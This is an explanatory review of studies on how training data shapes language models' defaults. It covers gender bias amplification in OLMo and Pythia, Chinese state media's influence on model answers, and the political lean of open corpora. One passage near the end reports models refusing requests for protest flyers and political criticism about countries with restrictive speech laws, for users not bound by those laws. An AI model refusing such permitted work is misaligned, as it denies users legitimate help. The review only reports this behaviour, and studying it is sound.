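Zhao and colleagues studied programs that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. In one collection, women were the cooks in about 66% of the training images of cooking, but the trained program labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of new images. For "serving", women's share rose from 60% to 88%.

Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points over 212 verbs, and 3.6 points over 66 kinds of object in a second collection. Fewer than half of the verbs showed any amplification. It was stronger, averaging 7.2 points, for verbs where one gender already had a share of more than 70%.

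Some of this amplification comes from making the program give only one answer. A program that gives each cook a 66% probability of being a woman will label every cook as a woman, just as greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, found that amplification on the first of these collections averaged 9.7 points in the program's top choices and 3.2 points in the probabilities behind them. When they adjusted the probabilities to remove nearly all of the 3.2 points, the top choices still showed 6.7 points of amplification. Forcing a single answer therefore caused most of the effect.

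A model trained to match the frequencies in its data should not amplify them in its probabilities. Jia and colleagues conjectured that the amplification they found came from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, because their model's probabilities became more extreme as it overfit. They measured 9.7 points of amplification, nearly double the 5.0 that Zhao and colleagues reported for the same collection, so the measure can depend heavily on the details of training and evaluation.

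Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested possible causes of bias amplification with artificial groups. In one experiment, they gave images one of two labels and inverted the colours of 80% of the images with one label and 20% of those with the other, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the clue too much, especially early in training. Amplification was also higher in very small and very large networks than in mid-sized ones.

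The difficulty of the task also affected how much the networks amplified bias. Inverted colours are much easier to recognise than the object in a picture. When Hall and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the networks had to predict the inversion using the object as the clue, the networks at first produced less bias than the data contained. They also blended two images and varied how visible each was. Amplification appeared mainly when the clue was easier to see than what the networks had to identify.

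Hall and colleagues did not test language models, and their explanation only partly applies to story prompts. A photograph usually shows whether the cook is a man or a woman, but a program may miss this because the kitchen is easier to recognise. A prompt such as "The plumber works" contains no evidence of the plumber's gender. If a model's output at temperature 1 is more skewed than the researcher's counts, either the model has learned the frequencies badly or the researcher has counted passages that are not comparable.

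### OLMo compared with its own corpus

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared OLMo 7B with its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 Dolma documents and searched them for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she", "him" or "husband".

They then gave 23 prompts about each occupation to the base model, a version with SFT, and an "Instruct" version that also had DPO. With four decoding settings and 50 responses to each prompt, they collected just over 3 million responses.

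Women were the majority in Dolma for only 28 of the 220 occupations. Their highest share was 84.8%, for "homemaker". In most occupations, women's share in Dolma was also lower than their share of the workforce in US labour statistics.

To summarise the skew, Thaler and colleagues used a stereotype score, which is the total variation distance between the observed shares and an even split. With two genders, this is

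score = |women's share − 0.5|

averaged over the occupations. A score of 0 means an even split everywhere, and 0.5 means that every occupation belongs entirely to one gender. Dolma's average was 0.25, equivalent to a 75:25 split, and the base model's was 0.35, equivalent to 85:15. The score ignores direction, since an occupation with 75% women scores the same as one with 25%.

The table shows the direction. The last three columns give the change in women's share between Dolma and each model's output, in percentage points.

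| Occupations | Score in Dolma | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | 0.27 | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Life and social science | 0.24 | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning and home care | 0.02 | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Average | 0.25 | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

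The base model thus made most male-dominated occupations more male than they were in the corpus. Its gender shares still correlated strongly with the corpus shares across occupations, under different prompts and decoding settings. This supports the association explanation, because the words that appear near an occupation predict the gender the model gives it.

### How much of the gap is real?

Decoding does not seem to be the main cause of the base model's extra skew. One of the four decoding settings was plain sampling at temperature 1, which does not sharpen the model's probabilities. Decoding and prompt type each had a statistically significant effect on women's share, but the regression that included them explained less than 3% of the variation in that share. Most of the variation was probably between occupations, so either effect could still be a few percentage points.

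The counting rules are a more serious problem. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words within sentences for Dolma, but for the models they classified whole responses and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Discarding mixed responses can itself create a skew. Suppose every response contains two gendered words, each with an independent 75% chance of being male. Both are male in 56% of responses and both are female in 6%. Once the mixed responses are discarded, 90% of the rest count as male, even though only 75% of the gendered words were male.

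Most gendered words in a passage about one person indicate the same gender, so the real effect must be smaller than in this example. But it is in the same direction as the reported amplification.

The count for Dolma also includes sentences such as "The nurse called him back", where the gendered word refers to someone else. These sentences move the figures for all occupations towards the corpus's general mix of male and female words, and can make the corpus look less stereotyped than it is. A fairer comparison would count only the words that refer to the worker, in both the corpus and the model's output. Thaler and colleagues did not report this comparison, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is probably an upper estimate of how much skew the model added.

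### What fine-tuning did to OLMo

The tuned versions of OLMo reversed the direction of the change. Women's share averaged 10.5 points above the corpus after SFT and 27.1 points above it in the Instruct version. The Instruct version had the same average stereotype score as Dolma, 0.25, but it over-represented women in most occupations, while Dolma under-represented them.

However, Thaler and colleagues did not give all three versions the same prompts. The base model received openings to complete, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", because it did not answer questions coherently. The tuned models received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". A personal profile differs from an ordinary sentence about plumbers, so some of the 19-point difference between the base and SFT versions may come from the different prompts.

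The SFT and Instruct versions did receive the same prompts, so the further 16.6-point difference between them is better evidence that training, in this case DPO, had an effect.

The data for both stages still leaned male. In the SFT examples, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. In the preference data used for DPO, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model towards women. That is plausible, since DPO trains a model on the contrast between two answers and doesn't train it to match the proportions in the preferred ones. They did not test this explanation by retraining the model on balanced pairs.

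Typicality bias, which strengthens whatever the base model already favours, could not turn a male majority into a female one by itself.

### OLMo 3 assumes more women

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compared the base version of a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, with the versions after SFT, DPO and RL. Each version wrote short narratives about a person with a given occupation and level of education. The prompt invited the model to fill in missing details, including the person's name, gender and ethnicity.

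The base model made the worker a woman more often than US labour statistics would suggest for nearly all of 84 occupations. The main experiment covered 15 of these occupations and used 9,600 narratives written from prompts that left the gender open. Gadhia and colleagues used another language model to identify each person's gender. When they tested it on narratives whose prompts had stated the gender, it was right for 90.5% of them.

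Post-training raised the share of women further. Compared with the base model, the ratio of women to men (the odds) was 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RL. The table shows what these odds ratios would mean for two hypothetical occupations.

| Women's share in the base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |

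Most of the change came with SFT. The estimates for DPO and RL are higher, but their confidence intervals overlap widely with SFT's (1.72 to 3.11), so the later increases are less certain.

The model's defaults were more female overall, but occupational stereotypes persisted. Compared with artists, the odds of a woman were about eight times as high for secretaries and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters. In the most male-dominated occupations, the model's share of women did not exceed their real share of the workforce.

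Low sampling temperatures probably exaggerated the lean towards women. Gadhia and colleagues sampled at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and the odds of a woman were lower at higher temperatures. This would happen if the model already favoured women in many occupations, because lowering the temperature makes likely outputs even more likely. Temperature cannot explain why the model favoured women in those occupations to begin with.

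### Looking for the cause in the fine-tuning data

Gadhia and colleagues searched the roughly 2.1 million examples used for SFT and found 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. If the odds had risen only in proportion to that surplus, they would have increased by a factor of about 1.08, far below the 2.31 the researchers measured.

Pairings with occupations explain the increase even less well. Most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men than with women in the SFT data, so a model that copied these associations should have written about more men. The researchers conclude that neither count accounts for the increase.

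This is strong evidence against a simple count of gendered words as the explanation for the skew, but weaker evidence against association. The researchers identified the gender of workers in the users' messages, but SFT usually trains a model to predict only the replies. If a user asks for a story about an engineer and the reply invents a woman called Elara, the model learns an association that the researchers didn't count.

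Many of the messages may also concern real people or specific tasks, as with the fan fiction in OLMo 3's post-training stories. The relevant count would cover only replies where the writer could choose the worker's gender. Gadhia and colleagues did not make that count or retrain the model on altered examples.

### Why the two base models disagree

Both studies found that post-training increased the share of women. Before post-training, OLMo 7B under-represented women, while OLMo 3 7B over-represented them.

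Thaler and colleagues calculated amplification relative to the training corpus, while Gadhia and colleagues compared the output with the labour force. The two baselines can give opposite results for the same model. If women are 20% of the engineers in a corpus, 30% of those in the workforce and 25% of those in a model's stories, the model over-represents women relative to its corpus and under-represents them relative to the workforce.

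But the baselines do not explain this disagreement. Women's share of most occupations was lower in Dolma than in the labour statistics, and the base version of OLMo 7B reduced it further. OLMo 7B therefore under-represented women by either baseline, while OLMo 3 over-represented them relative to the workforce.

The prompts are a more likely reason. The older model continued openings such as "The plumber works", while OLMo 3 was asked for a personal narrative about the worker's background, aspirations and challenges. Texts that follow such a request may feature women more often than ordinary sentences about plumbers do. The mention of gender and ethnicity may strengthen this effect, since it suggests that the writer is thinking about representation.

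The models also differ in their training data. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 on newer data, and the assistant-style text in its midtraining may already have given the base version a preference for female characters. OLMo 7B dates from when less AI-written text was available online.

These two studies don't show how much each difference contributes, because neither team ran its prompts on the other's model. Gadhia and colleagues also did not count occupations in OLMo 3's pretraining text, so the base model might be reproducing a female skew in that text, weakening one or creating one.

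Comparing a model's stories with labour-force data shows whether they reflect the real gender balance in each occupation, which matters to users. To test whether the training text explains the stories, researchers need to count how often each gender appears with each occupation in the corpus.

### Stories about men and women

Gadhia and colleagues also ran the experiment with the worker's gender stated in the prompt, which brings the results closer to default evaluations. A classifier scored how favourably each narrative portrayed its subject. In the base model, narratives about women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those about men. Occupation mattered far more, with a gap of 2.15 standard deviations between teachers (the highest) and mechanics (the lowest). A university education raised the score by 0.54 standard deviations.

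Post-training made the narratives less favourable to both men and women. It also made narratives about men more varied in content, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Narratives about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after SFT, and their variety did not differ significantly from the base model's after DPO and RL.

When the prompt didn't specify a gender, stories about women increased in variety at least as much as stories about men. A skew can therefore depend on whether the user mentions gender, and a test with only one kind of prompt would miss this.

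### Retraining with feminine pronouns

These comparisons cannot show that the gendered words in a corpus cause the skew in a model's output. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly by changing those words and repeating part of the training.

*Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* retrained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint shortly before the end of training. The retraining repeated the last 7% of the original run, about 21 billion tokens, with the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a second run repeated the last 21% with the same change. Any consistent difference from the original models should therefore come from the pronouns.

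One test used sentences from WinoBias, a dataset about people in stereotypically male or female occupations. For example, the model read a sentence about a mover and a librarian, then had to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias.

The retrained models chose the stereotypical pronoun less often at every size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. A second test compared the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a less stereotyped version. Bias on this test also fell at every size, though the results were noisy. General language ability, measured by how well the models predicted the last words of passages, declined only slightly.

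This is good causal evidence that the pronouns in training text affect a model's gender bias. It also shows that altering a small final part of training can be enough to change that bias, which is consistent with the Hubble experiments, where late text had a stronger influence. Biderman and colleagues did not alter the early part of training, so they did not measure how much the timing mattered.

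The experiment does not separate repetition from association. Replacing "he" with "she" everywhere makes feminine pronouns more common both overall and near words like "carpenter" and "nurse". A model that learned only to prefer "her" would choose it for both the librarian and the mover. WinoBias has about equally many cases of each kind, so this model would score about 0.5 and look unbiased without having learned anything new about either occupation.

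But a general preference for "her" cannot explain why the largest model fell below 0.5. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. A cleaner test of association would swap pronouns near certain occupations and make the opposite swaps elsewhere, keeping the total number of each pronoun the same.

### Stereotypes that survive prompting

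Users mostly encounter these associations when they prompt a model, and their prompts may include instructions or worked examples. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompting changes the occupational stereotypes of Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and two Llama 3 models, again using sentences from WinoBias.

Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to choose which worker the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, the researchers compared how often the model chose that worker with male and with female pronouns. A difference of zero means the pronoun's gender had no effect. They averaged the size of these differences over 40 occupations.

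Stereotypes had the largest effect on ambiguous sentences, such as "The carpenter called the nurse because she was late". When asked directly, without worked examples, Llama 3 8B had an average difference of 48.7 percentage points on these sentences and 7.3 points on sentences whose structure settled the answer. The larger Llama 3 70B had averages of 17.1 and 2.7 points. A test in which every question has a right answer would therefore understate how much these models rely on stereotypes when a question is open.

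The pattern of gender bias across occupations barely changed with prompting. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the models' next-word predictions on the bare sentences with their answers to explicit questions and found correlations of at least 0.94, though they do not claim that one causes the other. Instruction tuning also barely changed the pattern. The correlation between base and tuned versions was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, although the average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon.

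These correlations are much higher than the low to moderate ones that Thaler and colleagues found between OLMo's tuned versions and its corpus. One reason may be that Sivakumar and colleagues compared each model with itself. Their sentences also supply the pronoun, so a model's general preference for female characters is unlikely to show. A tuned model could write many more stories about women and still link "she" to the nurse rather than the carpenter.

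Worked examples reduced the size of the bias more than they changed its pattern. Llama 3 8B's average difference fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points when it was given 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, weighted towards the occupations where it was most biased. Its remaining biases still had a correlation of 0.91 with its original ones.

Stronger instructions also changed the pattern, but only in some models. One method uses neutral placeholders for the occupations, then repeats the question with the original words. It cut Llama 3 8B's average difference to about 6 points and the correlation to 0.69, but in Mistral and Falcon the correlation stayed above 0.9. Telling the models that all workers in certain occupations were of the unexpected gender reversed the pattern in both Llama models and in Mistral, but in Falcon the correlation with the original stereotypes was still 0.87.

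## State media in Chinese training text

Tracing a default evaluation, such as whether a model calls a government democratic, to the text behind it is much harder than counting gendered words near "plumber". Chinese official news makes the tracing easier than usual because the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party and other central bodies send newspapers scripts to print. The same favourable text therefore appears in many places, and researchers can search for it.

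Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, report six studies on subjects ranging from the contents of a web corpus to the answers of commercial assistants. They accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six results. Their case therefore depends on how well the studies rule out each other's alternative explanations.

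### Official text in a web corpus

In the first study, Waight and colleagues compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. One collection has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that their earlier work had identified as government-scripted. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. CulturaX is an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

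The comparison counted the five-word sequences that two documents, A and B, have in common. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure (cosine similarity) is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. An article with 100 sequences and a web page with 400 reach that score if they share 40, since 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2. A page can therefore match without reprinting a whole article. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One attributed 86% of the overlaps to one text copying the other or both copying a common source. The other attributed 95% to such copying.

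Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. The higher figures matter more for a question about a Chinese leader, because a model that matches conditional frequencies draws mainly on text about that subject.

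Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages share passages with official articles rather than reprinting them in full, which suggests that standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. Excluding government and news sites would leave most of the matching documents in the training data. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, since CulturaX had already been deduplicated.

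These counts show that an open corpus contains a lot of official wording about politics, but not that the matching passages praise the government or that any commercial model trained on them. The 1.64% probably understates state influence, because the two collections cover only part of what the state writes or controls. When Waight and colleagues searched a sample of CulturaX for text from Xinhua, the state news agency, and from the main state television news, they found higher match rates and the same concentration in political documents.

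### Completing official phrases

Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so the second study tested whether their models could complete official phrases from memory. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other CulturaX documents, and 1,000 typical of the other documents. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and counted a completion as a match if no more than about 40% of its characters differed from the original.

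The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rate for official phrases fell by about half.

Memorization explains the results for official phrases better than ease of guessing does. Waight and colleagues looked up each ten-word opening in a 5% sample of the Chinese documents and recorded how it continued. Of the general openings, 44% had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the official ones, so the official phrases were harder to guess.

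Waight and colleagues suggest that the models recall official phrases because these are repeated more often, but in their sample the typical official opening appeared 89 times and the typical general one 3,469 times. The published examples of general phrases are mostly copyright notices and disclaimers, which commercial developers may filter out. The developers' corpora may also contain more official news than CulturaX does. Outsiders cannot check either possibility, so the study is weak evidence about repetition, though good evidence that the models trained on official wording.

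Waight and colleagues also tested whether the models could reproduce whole passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half. They found 50 near-copies, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. Some were formulaic, such as messages of condolence to foreign leaders, but others reproduced long lists of policies. The near-copies were a tiny share of the attempts, but they suggest that the models had seen some full articles as well as scattered slogans. Neither test shows whether the models had also adopted the articles' opinions.

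### Training a model on scripted news

Only the third study changes the training text, so it provides most of the causal evidence. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripts by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third copy on ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, after removing anything that resembled the official articles.

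All versions then received the same short fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. Waight and colleagues asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version of Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning. The score is the percentage of answers judged more favourable, so 50% would mean no difference.

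After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most about 3 million. Unscripted news and ordinary web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table summarises how the models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples.

| Additional training text | Answer |
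|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a hybrid that separates party and government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

Single answers can mislead, however. The model trained on ordinary web text answered that Chinese local elections are fair and described a multi-party system with free voting. The model trained on unscripted state news also called them fair but added that candidates need government approval. The scores over all 144 questions are better evidence than any one answer, although they measure only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

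The comparison with unscripted news keeps the subject roughly constant, so something about the scripts themselves must have made the difference, but the experiment doesn't show what. The scripts may contain more praise, or they may repeat the same praise in more uniform words. Training another copy of the model on scripts reworded in many ways would help distinguish these explanations.

The effect of ordinary web text is also hard to interpret. The filter may have missed some official wording, or Chinese-language writing about China may be more favorable than the mostly English text that Llama 2 had learned from. If the second explanation is right, part of the change would have happened without state scripts.

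Several conditions probably made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the new articles came at the end of its pretraining, where text left a stronger trace in the Hubble experiments. The effect also weakened when Waight and colleagues translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese. But they found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

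Scripted news in Chinese also changed the model's answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, matching the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers changed too, but less. If commercial models have learned from similar text, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

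The fourth study tested that prediction. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator or whether China's parliament is a "rubber stamp". They translated each pair of answers into one language to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer. For questions about China, the raters picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

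The 52.8% figure averages differences in opposite directions. For many of these questions, most raters agreed that one answer was more favourable, but it was sometimes the Chinese one and sometimes the English one. The comparison therefore rules out that GPT-3.5 is more favourable about everything in Chinese, though the language of the prompt may still affect its answers when the subject isn't China.

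To test more models, Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus as judges. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Correcting for the judges' errors with a sample of human ratings barely changed the results. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

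The fifth study repeated the test with prompts that people had actually written, 822 from WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and the models were again more favourable in Chinese. Waight and colleagues estimate that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Nearly half of the political prompts they examined asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a slanted default could end up in text that the user passes on to others.

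These two studies show a difference between languages but do not establish its cause. Patriotic writing by ordinary people could produce the same gap as state scripts. Post-training could too, if developers do more of it in English and it makes English answers more critical or more guarded. The weaker effect after Chinese fine-tuning in the Llama experiment is consistent with the post-training explanation. The gap also does not show whether the Chinese answers are unusually favorable or the English ones unusually critical.

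### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested two explanations for why a model might describe a country more favorably in that country's own language. If people everywhere write more favorably about their own country, the difference should appear in every country. If state control of the media is responsible, it should appear mainly where the press is not free. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language, and measured press freedom with an index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

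The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured that country in its own language compared with English. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the two languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. This is good evidence against a general tendency to favour one's own country.

The pattern largely disappeared when the questions in each language were about the United States or China. It remained when Waight and colleagues compared the national language with Spanish instead of English, so unusually critical English text can't be the whole explanation. The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders, particularly with the Claude models, perhaps because those models avoid judging politicians.

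Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth and in how much text they put online. The least free group includes Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, whose languages make up very little of the web. A model trained on few facts about a government may default to bland approval whether or not the state wrote the text. The checks do not distinguish this effect of scarce data from state influence.

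The freest countries may contribute to the pattern too. Waight and colleagues cite research finding that competition between news outlets can increase demand for negative news. A model that is harsher about Norway in Norwegian may be reflecting a critical press. The media would still be affecting the model, but without any state praise.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

The models in these audits were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, but Messing, a co-author, describes a replication with models that were current then, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in the national language was −0.89. Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be more favourable in Chinese than the older ones.

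A correlation of −0.89 means that press freedom statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89² ≈ 0.79). Averaging many answers for each country removes much of the noise, so the link for any single answer is weaker. The result makes it unlikely that the original pattern was a quirk of older models, but it doesn't settle whether differences in wealth and online text explain the pattern.

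The methods also changed. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, a panel of six models judged most of the new answers, which reduces the risk that one judge's preferences decide the outcome. The researchers also excluded questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the remaining questions differ between models.

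Messing also reports that the newer models complete memorised phrases at much higher rates, though part of the increase may come from the new test procedure. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the new models were told to continue the text directly and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones. A match anywhere in the reply now counts. The researchers rescored the old replies by the same rule, but a shorter reply has fewer places for a match. Comparing official and general phrases within one model avoids most of this problem, and the newer models still complete official phrases at least as often as general ones.

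The gap between a model's Chinese and English answers can understate its slant if it favours China in both languages, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does. Its Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already very favourable. When the researchers compared models in the same language, it ranked first for favourability in both Chinese and English. *Model Audit* puts its odds of giving the more favourable answer at about 40 times those of the average model. This is weak evidence of the influence of training text alone, because a Chinese developer may use more Chinese text but is also subject to government regulation that can affect post-training.

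### Volume, wording and language

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large volume of a particular kind of content, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere.

The volume of official text corresponds to repetition. Such text makes up a small part of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, but up to almost a quarter of those on some political subjects. In the Llama experiment, adding favourable articles produced favourable answers, which is evidence that volume matters. The phrase completions do not show that more copies led to better recall.

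Consistent wording involves both repetition and association, because a standard phrase repeats the same string and keeps placing a leader's name next to the same words of approval. None of the six studies counted how often such words occur near a name, so the role of association remains an inference. Uniform wording can give a claim an advantage over contradictory ones, but in Hubble, models sometimes learned a fact better from paraphrases than from identical copies.

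Scarcity applies when a language has little other text. Waight and colleagues tested this outside politics with childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries. They used each country's main language to ask three models at what age a child should receive a certain dose, without naming the country. All three models most often gave the age in the American schedule. When the country's own advice differed, they still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time.

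The more a language was confined to one country, the more likely the models were to give that country's vaccination schedule. This fits the idea that an institution has more influence where few others write in its language. It also shows that models default to the best-documented country's schedule where local text is scarce. But the wording of vaccination advice may differ between countries in other ways, and the researchers did not count the relevant documents in a corpus.

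CulturaX contains 189 million Chinese documents, so Chinese is hard to call a scarce language. It also only just passes the sixth study's 70% threshold, with about 71% of its speakers living in mainland China. Chinese text that criticises the government may still be scarce.

### What censorship removes

Censorship can change a model's default framing by removing critical text, even if no favourable text is added. Suppose people write 600 favourable and 400 critical documents about a leader, so 60% are favourable. If censors delete 300 of the critical ones, the favourable share rises to 86%. The state would have to publish 1,800 more favourable documents to reach the same share without deleting anything.

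A model that only matched frequencies would have the same default in both cases. But it would still have 400 critical documents to learn from after the flood of articles, and only 100 after the deletions. If the scarcity explanation is right, deletion should make it harder than the flood would for the model to produce the critical view, even when a user asks for it.

Waight and colleagues describe flooding and censorship as the twin powers of state media control, but their studies test only flooding. The corpus search counts text that survived censorship, and the Llama experiment adds articles without removing any. Researchers could test the effect of censorship by adding critical Chinese documents to a model's training data and measuring how many it takes to change the model's answers.

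By a rough measure, text from Chinese Wikipedia, one alternative source, is much scarcer than official text. Waight and colleagues searched for both in the same way, using collections of similar size, and official text matched about 12 times as many documents. Their higher figure of 41 times compares official matches only with pages on Wikipedia's own site, so it misses Wikipedia text that other sites have copied.

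Criticism can also be scarce for commercial reasons. State media articles are usually free, while many independent newspapers charge readers. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the American think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), adds that most major established news sites now block AI companies' crawlers. The report is mainly about which sources assistants cite when they search the web, but the same barriers could keep independent journalism out of future training data.

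A model may refuse to write criticism even if its training text contained it, so a lack of criticism in the output doesn't prove that the training text lacked it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ ...*, describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% of the same requests about five freer countries. All the requests came from Australia, where those restrictive laws do not apply.

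Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused some of the flyers, and its reasoning cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals concerning Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused none of the political requests. Gaps in the training text are unlikely to explain that difference. The models that refused had apparently learned about the restrictions and applied them to users who were not subject to them.

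## Left and right in open training corpora

Unlike Chinese official news, left-wing and right-wing opinion on the English-language web has no shared script to search for, so researchers have to classify each document by its content. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this on a large scale in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They chose models whose training corpora do not overlap: Pythia (trained on the Pile), Falcon 2 (trained on the web corpus RefinedWeb) and OLMo. The current version of their study focuses on OLMo 3 and adds counts for OLMo 2.

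### Counting political documents

The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers text without political content and political text that takes no clear side. If only one model labelled a document left- or right-leaning, the researchers used that label. If one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's label.

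| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 3 SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 pretraining | 4.26% | 1.55% | 2.8 |
| OLMo 2 midtraining | 5.27% | 1.69% | 3.1 |
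| OLMo 2 SFT | 1.48% | 0.13% | 11.8 |
| OLMo 2 DPO | 1.85% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus. The factor ranges from 2.3 to about 12 if OLMo 2 represents the OLMo family, and from 1.7 to 6.3 if OLMo 3 does. Political text makes up a larger share of the pretraining and midtraining data than of the post-training data, by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 in OLMo 2. Across the OLMo 3, Falcon and Pythia corpora, the factor is 1.7 to 2.7.

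### How reliable are the labels?

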